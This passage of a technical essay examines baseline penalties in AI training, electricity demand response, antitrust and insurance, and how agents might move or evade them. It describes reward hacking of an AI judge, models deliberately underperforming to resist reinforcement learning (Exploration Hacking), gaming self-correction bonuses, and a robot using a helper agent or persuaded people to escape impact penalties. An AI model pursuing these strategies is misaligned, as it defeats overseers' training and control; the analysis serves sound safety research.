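and the probability of an accepted wrong answer can't change by more than √(KL/2). Suppose the checker accepts half of the reference's answers and β is 25. The divergence then stays below 0.02 nats, and the probability of an accepted wrong answer changes by at most 10 percentage points. If the reference gives such answers 30% of the time, the trained model gives them between 20% and 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, the bound on the divergence is 5 nats, and the formula no longer limits the change at all.

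The penalty can increase errors. Suppose the checker accepts both a right and a wrong answer, so both earn the same reward. If the model currently gives the right answer 90% of the time and the reference gives it only 60% of the time, the penalty pulls the model back towards 60%. Moya and colleagues work through a similar case with a closely related penalty, which keeps the ratio of two answers' probabilities close to the reference's.

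They also prove that no penalty based only on the policy, the reference and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking fewer right ones. Training would proceed the same way if the right and wrong answers among those the checker accepts were swapped, so it can't favour the right ones in both cases. A trainer needs other information about which answers are correct.

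### References that move

One way to stop a weak reference from holding a model back is to replace it during training with a copy of the current model. He and colleagues do this periodically for image generators. In theory it only weakens the penalty. If one round of training reaches its optimum, the new policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). When this policy becomes the reference for a second round, the next optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β). After k rounds it is

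π_ref · exp(k · r/β)/Z

which is the same as a single round with β divided by k.

Resetting the reference can quickly remove the protection the original gave. In the earlier example, the correct reference held the bad answer to about 2% of responses after one round. After a second round with a reset reference, the model would give it 99.8% of the time. The reference is now set by the model's own past behaviour, as the baseline was when a party's last choice determined the next baseline.

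Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nevertheless found that resets can improve a model's true performance. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A large reward model defined the true preferences, and a smaller one, trained to imitate it, supplied the training reward. They also trained models to follow general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's answers to a set of comparison answers.

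| Task and model | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty, reset reference |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

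For the smallest Pythia model, none of the β values that Ackermann and colleagues tried with a fixed reference worked as well as resetting the reference, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. They think resets help because, if a round continues after the reward has stopped rising, the model settles where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward. They found that the reward model was more accurate there, so the next round began with a more reliable reward.

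The formula describes only the optimum of each round, so it can't rule out such an effect. But the benefit didn't carry over to the instruction task, where resets made little difference to the two smaller models and hurt the largest.

### Training without the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo left out the KL penalty for tasks where fixed rules check the answer, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. The penalty slows learning, and there is less for it to protect against when the checker is reliable.

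Their own experiments with school mathematics problems support this distinction. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models with rewards from either fixed rules or an AI judge. They also tested a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient, which needs no reference policy. This penalty favours the same flat regions that they credit for the success of resets. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

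| Reward and model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rules, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When fixed rules scored the answers, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. When an AI judge scored them, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems if it was trained without a penalty. In one run, the smaller model filled its answers with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge scored highly. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage, but the gradient penalty did better in every case. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a gradient penalty could also steer a model towards wrong answers if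 the reward is wrong across a whole region, though they didn't see this happen.

Another option is to make the reward model more cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeatedly took the highest-scoring of 64 sampled summaries and trained the reward model to score it lower, while still matching the human preferences in the data. They then trained a model to write summaries, with and without a KL penalty, and had an AI judge compare its summaries with ones written by people.

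| Reward model | KL penalty | Preferred to the human summary | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Cautious | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Cautious | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Dropping the penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model but improved the results with the cautious one. The best model was 114 nats from the reference, so a large divergence doesn't by itself mean a model has gone wrong. But it scored only 0.6 percentage points higher than the model trained with the ordinary reward model and a penalty, so the experiment gives a summariser's developer little reason to switch.

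A method from He and colleagues takes a middle course by penalising only some outputs. They compare how the reward model and two other reward models rank each image, and penalise only the images that the first ranks much higher than the others do. They report that penalising about 10% of images was enough to prevent the model being trained from exploiting the reward, which leaves the rest free to move away from a weak reference. The method would not penalise an error that all three reward models share.

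## Whether trained agents learn to move the baseline

When trainers reset a reference policy to the current model, the model's current behaviour becomes its next baseline. An agent could in principle exploit this by behaving differently now to get a more lenient baseline later.

### What counts as moving the baseline

An agent games the estimator if it changes its behaviour because the change shifts the baseline. In the earlier example, a party that would choose 10 with no penalty chooses 7.43 when the estimate gives half its weight to the party's own conduct, and the estimate rises to 5.71. If the estimate were fixed at 5.71, the same party would choose (10 + 3 · 5.71)/4, or 6.79. The estimate is 5.71 in both cases, so the party adds the extra 0.64 only because doing so raises the estimate.

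By this test, the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment did not game the baseline. The reference policy stayed the same throughout training, and the teacher found a behaviour to which that policy already gave too much probability.

An agent can learn to manipulate the baseline estimate without any model of how it is calculated. A Q-learning program only records which actions led to higher returns, so if a high price in one round reduces the penalties in the next ten, its estimate for the high price goes up. A language model might instead work out how the baseline is calculated and plan around it. Its notes could reveal that plan, but a Q-learning program that behaves the same way has no plan to find.

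### Three conditions

A trained agent will learn to move the baseline only if its actions affect the baseline, the gain from moving it arrives within the agent's training horizon, and the agent finds that gain through exploration.

How far ahead an agent looks depends on the discount factor and on where an episode ends. Chica and colleagues' simulated platforms valued each round at 0.05 times the one before, so they would hardly ever give up profit now for a better baseline later. If trainers update a baseline only between episodes, the gain from moving it falls outside the episode's return, so training doesn't reinforce moving it.

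Exploration is easy when each small change is rewarded separately. In the earlier example of an electricity customer with a ten-day average and two events ahead, one extra kWh on one day costs 15 cents and earns 25. A program that varied the customer's consumption at random could learn this gradually. A scheme that brings a reward only when complete is much harder to find. If the scheme takes 20 particular moves in a row, and the agent picks each move at random from five options, the agent succeeds about once in 95 trillion attempts.

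| Baseline | Do the agent's actions change it? | Does the gain arrive in time? | Can trial and error find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference policy, or Nash price computed in advance | No | – | – |
| Reference policy reset between rounds of training | Yes | Usually not | Not if the gain comes too late |
| Average of the agent's recent conduct | Yes | Yes, if the horizon covers the next few penalties | Yes, in small steps |
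| Average price of all firms, including the agent's | Yes | Immediately | Yes, in small steps |
| Inaction from the start, in an exact simulator | No | – | – |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes, within the episode | Depends on how many steps the scheme takes |
| Model of inaction retrained on the agent's own records | Yes | Only if retraining happens within the horizon | Unclear |

### Programs that have moved an estimate

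A baseline taken from recent conduct can meet all three conditions, and a study of a battery controller shows how strong the incentive can be. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulated a Honolulu household with solar panels and two home batteries, enrolled in a demand response programme. Each day the controller planned 35 days ahead and chose the schedule with the lowest expected cost. Its instructions did not mention inflating the baseline. The table shows the household's average electricity use between 5 and 9 p.m. over a simulated year, with negative numbers for power sent to the grid.

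| | No programme | Payment of $2 per kW a month | Payment of $10 per kW a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (kW) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Use during events (kW) | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Measured reduction (kW) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| Share of the reduction due to a higher baseline | – | 66% | 73% |

Ellman and Xiao note that owners of such batteries may manipulate their baselines without knowing it. The exact shares are less certain, because measuring the inflation also requires a counterfactual. Without the programme, many battery schedules would have cost the household the same while using different amounts of power in the evening. The researchers chose one with almost no evening use, and another choice would have changed the 66%.

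In a shorter test, which covered one week and used a three-day baseline, a controller that planned only two days ahead achieved a measured reduction 13% to 15% smaller than one that planned for the whole week. The published figures don't show how much of that difference came from the baseline.

This controller already had the payment formula, so it didn't have to discover anything. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) comes closer to testing whether training finds a way to manipulate a baseline. In its simulated market, one trader also has outside holdings whose value depends on a benchmark computed from the market's transactions. The trader used either simple fixed strategies or strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning. Manipulating the benchmark reduced the trader's earnings in the market but earned it significantly more from the outside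 holdings.

The theory predicts this pattern, since the trader accepts a loss on its trades to move an estimate and profit elsewhere. But the benchmark estimates a market value rather than a counterfactual, and it determines a payoff rather than a penalty. The researchers also built in the incentive, so the result shows that a program can exploit such an incentive, but not how often one arises.

### Bonuses measured from a model's own first attempt

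Some training methods for language models use the model's own conduct a moment earlier as the baseline. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model that answers a question twice. The second answer earns a bonus of

c · (reward for the second answer − reward for the first answer)

where c is ideally above 1. The purpose is to stop the model from giving its best answer immediately and never learning to correct itself.

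Suppose c is 2 and a right answer earns 1. Two right answers earn 1 + 1 = 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If training credits the first answer with the whole total, the model gains by getting it wrong on purpose. Crediting the first answer only with its own reward removes this incentive, because the later gain no longer counts toward it.

This calculation shows that the incentive exists, but not that any model has acted on it. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write the code for a chart from its image, includes an optional bonus of the same kind. The model's first attempts improved during training, whereas gaming the bonus would have made them worse, but this result doesn't isolate the bonus's effect.

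### Defeating the stepwise baseline with a second agent

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent could escape a stepwise inaction penalty by building a helper, a second agent with the same goal. In the example from *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot on a grid earns a reward when it or its helper reaches a blue button. The penalty is attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, so the robot pays for changing how quickly it could get there. The argument has four steps:

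- Under the stepwise baseline, an idle robot pays nothing, because the actual state is then the same as the baseline state.
- The helper acts whether or not the robot does, so whatever the helper does is part of the baseline.
- Once the helper is running, the robot can stay idle and pay no penalty for the rest of the episode, while the helper pursues the blue button without restriction.
- Building the helper needn't cost anything either. If the robot programs it to wait for two turns, the robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its score on the auxiliary goal doesn't change.

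The baseline estimate can be perfectly accurate throughout. The robot has changed what would happen if it did nothing.

Inaction rollouts block this version because the robot really is idle after building the helper, so the helper can't behave one way in the rollout and another in reality. If the designer rolls out some other policy, the robot can again program the helper to protect the robot's score as long as the robot follows that policy, and to do anything once the robot deviates from it.

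With inaction rollouts, the penalty is in effect measured against an inaction baseline that starts when the robot builds the helper. The robot can no longer move the baseline, but it can still exploit the deviation measure, which counts only the robot's own abilities. Suppose the shortest route to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the robot took that route, it would gain the ability to reach the red button quickly and would be penalized for it. The helper can take the route instead while the robot waits at the start, which leaves the robot's score unchanged.

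The robot would still be penalized if the helper were about to press the red button, because the robot could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, which would raise its score. The limit on gaining an ability has become a weaker limit on using it. The robot also has to give up control of the helper, because if the helper obeyed its orders, the helper's abilities would count as the robot's own.

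The argument fails for penalties on lost abilities. If the robot gives its only legs to an independent helper, it can't reach the red button and incurs the penalty. The argument also fails when the penalty compares the state of the world with an inaction baseline, because the penalty then applies no matter who caused the change. The table combines these results with those in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* and *Subagents and impact measures*.

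| What the penalty counts | Stepwise baseline without rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | The helper removes the penalty | The helper makes no difference |
| Abilities the agent loses | The helper removes the penalty | The limit still holds |
| Abilities the agent gains | The helper removes the penalty | The helper mostly escapes the limit |

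### Replies to the argument

A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* replied that the stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, so a helper built by the robot poses no new problem. With rollouts, the designer can choose auxiliary goals that a helper is bound to affect. One such goal is to reach any state other than the one before the robot built the helper. An idle robot with no helper would stay in that state, but a helper would soon change it, so the robot would be penalized for building one.

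Armstrong answered that the penalty for building the helper has to be larger than the penalty for every other useful action, because designers set the strength of the penalty so that the agent still does something. A helper can control its effects very finely, so building one may be among the least penalised options. The commenter agreed that the comparison matters and added a reason the agent might favour a helper. On a winding road, the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise a driver for every turn of the wheel, since idling at any point leads to a crash. Building a helper replaces this with an inaction baseline, which doesn't penalise those turns.

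Another possible remedy is to also count the helper's abilities, but this requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button. The boulder does the helper's job, but it makes no sense to ask how quickly it could have reached the red button if it had tried.

An agent can reduce a penalty on its abilities without a helper, by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without ever being able to step onto it.

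Armstrong worked out these examples by hand, and no agent learned the strategy. Two of the three conditions can be met, since the stepwise baseline responds to the robot and the gain can arrive within one episode. The third, exploration, is doubtful because a program that learns by random trial would almost never assemble and program a helper by accident. An agent that could plan as well as Armstrong wouldn't need to discover the strategy by chance.

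### Effects that pass through people

People can play the helper's role too. Suppose a robot would benefit if a wall came down. Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the robot is penalized for knocking the wall down itself, but it can avoid that penalty by persuading the owner to do it. The wall is still standing when the conversation ends, and by the time the owner starts the demolition, it is part of the baseline because it would happen even if the robot did nothing.

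An inaction baseline would include the intact wall, so the robot would be penalized. But it would also be penalized for anything else people did because of its actions. If the robot tidied a workshop and the owner then built a table there, the table would count as a deviation. The robot would therefore have a reason to stop people from reacting to its work, for example by hiding the work.

Designers disagree about how serious that is. Some think that keeping people from acting is itself a large effect, so a good deviation measure would penalise it and the robot would avoid influencing people. Others think that unless the designer specifies which kinds of influence are acceptable, no baseline can distinguish a robot manipulating someone from a robot doing something ordinary that a person freely responds to.

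Rollouts help only as far as the model can predict what people will do. A model that failed to predict the owner's decision would show the wall standing in both futures and assign no penalty to the conversation. Training could then favour the methods of influence whose effects the model predicts worst. This would exploit an existing error without moving the baseline. Like the helper argument, this one rests on reasoning instead of experiments.

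### What pricing agents wrote about a hidden penalty

Garra checked whether language-model agents had noticed the penalty on their prices by searching their plans for strings such as "penalty", "fine" and "regulat", and found no clear sign that they had. Most matches concerned ordinary competition or were accidental, such as "refine", "fine-tune" and the market's "self-regulation".

In one note, an agent records a profit of $26.16 at a price of $1.70 when its rival charged $1.69, and calls this a "severe penalty for being undercut". The market's demand formula gives a profit of about $29.90 at those prices, and only about 50 cents more if the rival had also charged $1.70. The agent therefore blamed its competitor for a shortfall that came mostly from the regulator's deduction.

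The agent could still have lowered its price in response, so a penalty can influence an agent that misunderstands it. A keyword search for signs that agents recognised the penalty would miss one that adapted to it but gave another explanation. The notes can show awareness, though, since agents whose prompt mentioned a regulator sometimes wrote about complying with antitrust law.

The experiment can't show whether agents would move a baseline, because the benchmark was fixed at the Nash price. The agents' prices affected the detection probability and the running total of overcharges, but not the benchmark used to calculate those overcharges. The agents also weren't trained in the market, so the result provides little evidence about what agents would learn through reinforcement learning.

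### Models that hold back during training

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies a different way of influencing training, in which language models resist it by deliberately avoiding trying certain actions during reinforcement learning in order to influence what they learn. The training method used in the experiments samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same low reward, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

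The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters to underperform on particular tasks, then tried to restore its performance with reinforcement learning. On one set of programming tasks, it kept underperforming for more than 500 training steps, while a model that had only been told to underperform recovered fully within 100. In another test, the trained model learned normally in one context but became less accurate in the context where it had learned to underperform, even though accuracy was rewarded. Training it on examples of good answers, which doesn't depend on the answers the model generates, quickly restored its performance.

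When a prompt told current models only that they were in training, they seldom held back to avoid being changed by it unless they had been taught to. When 12 models could instead read about the training in files, a judge model classified 17.9% of trials as exploration hacking with the least informative files and 23.3% with the most informative. Jang and colleagues found that many models reasoned about the training but didn't act on that reasoning.

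None of these experiments penalised a model for departing from a baseline. If a trainer set each target from the model's earlier scores, holding back would also make later targets easier, as it does for a manager facing a ratchet. The bonuses for self-correction do use such a baseline, but they haven't been shown to make models hold back. A direct experiment would train one agent against a baseline that depends on its behaviour, train a copy against the same baseline values supplied as fixed numbers, and compare their behaviour.

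## Ways to make a baseline penalty tolerate error and manipulation

A party can't easily move a baseline that leaves out its own data. Harrington suggests that after a cartel ends, an economist could separately estimate the price each firm would have charged without the cartel, using prices from before the cartel and only the other firms' prices from after it.

The table applies this to Harrington's simulation with two firms and moderate damages. It shows how each firm's payoff changes when prices rise by 1 from the Nash price of 18.18.

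| Who raises the price by 1 | Baseline uses both firms' later prices | Baseline uses only the other firm's |
|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | That firm gains 4.2 | That firm loses 0.5 |
| Both firms | Each gains 13.2 | Each gains 13.2 |

A firm that raises its price alone now reduces only its rival's damages, so it no longer has an incentive to do so. But the two firms still have an incentive to raise their prices together, because each then reduces the other's damages by 9.4 and earns 3.8 more in current profit, as before.

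The firms may not need an agreement. In Harrington's model, they set prices once, at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. But with his demand curve, if one firm raises its price by 1, its rival's best response is to raise its own by 0.45. If the rival does so while the court is still collecting prices, the first firm's damages fall by 4.2.

*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) applies the same idea to local monopolies. The regulator sets each firm's price from the costs of identical firms elsewhere. Suppose three firms each have a unit cost of 10, and one of them cuts its cost to 9. It would gain nothing if its price followed its own cost, but it keeps the whole saving if its price is the average cost of the other two. However, if all three have costs of 10 but report 12, each receives 12 and earns an extra 2 per unit.

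Economists disagree about how serious the risk of collusion is. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, modelled two identical firms that interact repeatedly, and found collusion harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. Fujimoto (2012) argues that collusion among identical firms doesn't threaten the efficient outcome.

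The method is less accurate when firms differ. If one firm can't get its cost below 14 per unit and another can produce for 10, paying each the other's cost gives the first a loss of 4 per unit and the second an undeserved gain of 4. Shleifer's scheme can adjust only for differences the regulator observes.

### Holding out a control group

A control group replaces the estimated baseline with a measured one. *Baseline Accuracy Work Group Proposal* (2017), written for California ISO, which operates most of the state's grid, describes two kinds of control group for demand response. In a randomised trial, the programme picks some participants before an event and doesn't ask them to cut their electricity use. A matched control group consists of similar customers outside the programme. Texas's grid operator mainly uses control groups to calculate payments for programmes that control home air conditioners.

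One household can barely influence the average of thousands of others, and a hot afternoon raises consumption in both groups. If consumption varies between homes with a standard deviation of s, the number of control homes needed to measure the average to within E, with 95% confidence, is

n = (1.96 · s/E)²

Suppose s is 1.5 kW and the real reduction is 0.5 kW per home. Measuring that reduction to within 10%, or 0.05 kW, takes about 3,460 control homes, provided the group that cuts back is much larger. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of control homes needed. If the homes' consumption on earlier days explains three quarters of the variation between them, about 860 control homes are enough for the 0.05 kW margin.

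The held-out homes don't cut back, so holding out 3,460 of them reduced the programme's total savings by about 1.7 MW in each event. A control group also measures an average, which is little help with a single customer like the Rumford paper mill. With matched groups, a company that chose its own comparison customers could pick heavy users, so the California proposal includes statistical checks on the groups.

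*Comments on 5/13 call*, a response to a later California ISO consultation, points out that frequent events leave few ordinary days for averaging past consumption but don't distort a control group. It also notes that control groups can be impractical for independent companies, which struggle to get data on customers outside their programmes.

### Paying for a truthful report

The customer often knows its own baseline better than anyone else. Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, therefore ask customers to report it and make exaggeration unprofitable. Their simplest version works as follows:

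- Before an event, each customer reports how much electricity it expects to use.
- The programme calls on a few customers at random and pays them for every kWh below their report.
- The other customers pay a penalty for every kWh by which they fall short of their report.

Suppose electricity costs $0.15 per kWh, the reward is $1.15 and the penalty is $0.15. A customer that adds 1 kWh to its report earns $1.15 if the programme calls on it. Otherwise it loses $0.15, either by paying the penalty or by wasting a kWh to avoid it. If α is the probability of a call, exaggeration doesn't pay as long as

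α · 1.15 ≤ (1 − α) · 0.15

which means that α can be at most 11.5%. At 10%, each exaggerated kWh loses the customer 2 cents on average. At 20% it gains 11 cents, and the customer does best by reporting as much as the rules allow. Reporting too little only reduces the reward.

Because calls must be rare, the programme needs many customers. If each can save 5 kWh, a reduction of 100 kWh takes 20 customers, but the programme has to enrol about 173. It also has to set one reward high enough for the most reluctant customer. Muthirayan and colleagues put the total cost at $1.51 per kWh, against a theoretical minimum of about $0.71. In a fuller version of the programme, customers also report how much they value electricity, and each customer's reward depends on the others' reports. This reduces the cost to $0.84 per kWh.

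The proof assumes that customers know exactly how much they will use. Suppose instead that a customer is equally likely to need 4 or 6 kWh, and that α is 11.5%. Raising its report from 5 to 6 still earns $1.15 if the programme calls, but now costs $0.15 only if the customer isn't called and needs just 4. The customer therefore reports 6, although its average use is 5. *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* (2022) addresses this by having customers report the probability distribution a day ahead and the actual figure in real time. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019) has them report only a baseline and allows some inflation, but less than under California's averaging method.

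### A default fixed by contract

The two sides can also agree on the comparison in advance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes this for insuring AI agents that make payments, send emails or change databases. For each such action, the contract names a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The operator can't change the default after seeing the charge. Before the agent acts, the insurer calculates a toll:

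toll = max(0, ρ(L if the agent acts) − ρ(L if it takes the default))

L is the loss by the end of the contract, assuming the same later behaviour in both cases, and ρ converts an uncertain loss into a price. Chen's main example of ρ is

ρ(L) = (1/γ) · log E[exp(γL)]

where a larger γ gives more weight to rare, large losses. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and its default loses nothing. With γ = 0.001, the toll is about $17, compared with an average loss of $10.

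The contract specifies which counterfactual to use, but someone still has to estimate both losses with a simulator, a learned model or past records. If the simulator estimated the chance of loss at 0.5%, the toll would be about half as large.

An operator might try to reduce the toll by splitting one large action into many small ones. To prevent this, Chen bases the toll on the running total E of the agent's exposure, such as the amount it has refunded so far. An action that adds ΔE costs

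Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

where Φ is a price schedule. When these tolls are added up, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ(final total) − Φ(starting total), however the operator divides the actions. For example, if refunds cost nothing up to $100 and 50 cents per dollar after that, a single refund of $1,000 costs $450. Ten refunds of $100 cost nothing for the first and $50 for each of the other nine, which is also $450.

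This result depends on the insurer seeing every action, attributing it to the right operator, and updating the total before pricing the next one. Past actions must also affect the risk only through that total, and any outside conditions that affect the risk must be ones the operator can't reset by opening a new session, relabelling an action or using another agent. Chen acknowledges that simple contracts fail the last requirement by default.

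In a companion paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) calculates that ten refunds of $100 spread over ten sessions cost nothing, because each session has its own free allowance. Chen's remedy is to add up the refunds from all sessions under common control and charge 50 cents per dollar from the first dollar, for a total of $500. This works only if the insurer can tell that the sessions belong to the same operator.

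Failed actions create another loophole. If an agent's command is so badly formatted that the system rejects it, under a simple contract the outcome would count as safe and the operator would pay nothing. In one set of tests, the model Kimi-K2.5 failed about 36% of the time. Failing avoided an average toll of about $7,130. An operator that gains $1,350 from a successful action, before the toll, and loses $500 from a failed one would therefore prefer failure unless each failure carried a fee of at least about $5,280.

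Chen doesn't claim that tolls make agents safer overall. An agent that has no safer way to do its task may refuse the task. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) tests the system in four agent environments but presents it as an evaluation framework, not an established benchmark.

### Deciding who bears the error

When some error is unavoidable, the designer can still choose who bears it. In the earlier example, a party would choose 10 without a penalty, the true baseline is 4, and the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2 to 6. The penalty is 6 for every unit above a threshold. The table compares five thresholds, two of which use a second, independent estimate of the same quality.

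| Penalty starts at | What the party chooses | Average penalty for a party that stays at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate plus 2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| The higher of two estimates | 5.5 | 1 |
| The estimate | 5.2 | 3 |
| The lower of two estimates | 4.7 | 5 |
| The estimate minus 2 | 4.0 | 12 |

A tolerance band, as in the first row, protects innocent parties, but the public suffers extra harm from the error. In the last row, the party behaves as the designer wants but is penalized heavily for conduct that deserves no penalty, and it may leave if it can.

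How a penalty combines two baseline estimates also affects how easily a party can manipulate it. The party has to inflate only one estimate if the penalty starts above the higher one, but both if it starts above the lower one. Neither rule helps if both estimates share the same bias. The recommender penalty with two baselines worked differently, because its baselines represented different ideas of what users would want.

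In Chen, the operator bears the error. The agent starts with a budget and may take an action only if an upper bound on that action's toll fits within what is left. The system then subtracts the bound from the budget. If there is a 95% probability that all the bounds hold, the true tolls stay within the budget with at least that probability. In the recorded tests, the average amount reserved was about five times the average loss from a destructive action, so such cautious bounds use up the budget quickly. The bounds may also fail when the agent's choices depend on them, because its actions may then differ from those used to calibrate the bounds.

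Pessimistic calibrated regret similarly counts missing data against sellers. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes the standard remedy for limited data when planning with learned models, which is to score each action by a lower bound on its value. The agent then avoids actions for which it has little data, including good ones.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

An ordinary imitator averages the predictions of many models of how people behave. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a cautious bound for reference policies, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any model that is still plausible. The table shows an example with two equally plausible models.

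| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary imitator | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an email | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Forward it | 40% | 49% | 44.5% | 40% |
| Delete the account | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Ask a person for help | – | – | – | 10% |

An agent penalised for diverging from the ordinary imitator could make deletion certain with a divergence of log 200, or 5.3 nats. If the cautious imitator were the reference, the divergence would be infinite. The probabilities in the last column add up to 90% because the agent asks for help the rest of the time.

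If the true model of people is among those kept, the lowest probability given by any kept model can't be higher than the true one. The agent's divergence from the cautious imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from real people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The method ranks models by plausibility and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. The chance of ever dropping the true model is below δ if α is smaller than δ times that model's initial weight. A smaller α is safer but keeps more models, which leads to more requests for help.

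Those requests become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum. The total number of requests could still grow without limit. For instance, an agent that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and make about 2,000 requests in a million steps.

The rule also gives up some performance because it rules out both brilliant and terrible actions that people would never take. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow at most "decently-superhuman performance". The rule doesn't prevent harm that people sometimes cause, and resetting the reference to the trained model would remove the guarantee.

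No efficient version exists yet. Comparing a group of trained models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

### Testing with a wrong baseline

A designer who can repeat the training can measure how much a baseline error matters, but first needs to estimate how large the error might be. California ISO's working group did this with placebo days, which are ordinary days treated as if customers had been asked to cut back. Because no one had asked them to, any gap between the baseline and actual consumption was error. The group planned to repeat the test hundreds of times with slightly different samples to separate consistent bias from errors that cancel out.

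The designer then trains the agent separately with the original baseline, with the baseline shifted down and up by that amount, and with no penalty. The change in behaviour divided by the change in the baseline gives the share of the error that passes through to behaviour. The table shows the results this test would give in the earlier model with a squared penalty, where the party chooses 10 if there is no penalty.

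| Penalty strength | Baseline of 2 | Baseline of 4 | Baseline of 6 | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 3 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 75% |
| λ = 0.1 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9% |

The runs without a penalty are necessary because a low share can have two causes. In the second row, the error makes little difference only because the penalty itself has little effect.

In Garra's market, the test could use benchmarks of 1.40, 1.473 and 1.55 and compare the final prices. The penalty as a share of gross profit, which Garra also tracked, would be a poor measure because it would fall to zero once prices reached the benchmark, even if the benchmark was wrong. If final prices varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, seven runs at each benchmark would be enough to distinguish full pass-through from none. They would probably not be enough to detect a pass-through of one quarter, which would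 change the price by less than 4 cents between the lowest and highest benchmarks.

A test shift in the baseline should resemble the error the designer fears. For a language model's reference policy, small random changes to common answers would reveal little about rare, dangerous ones. A better test would raise the reference's probability of one known bad answer from one in a million to one in a thousand and check whether the trained model starts giving it. If the baseline depends on the party's own conduct, the designer should alter the estimator and keep it running during training, so that the party can still influence the baseline.
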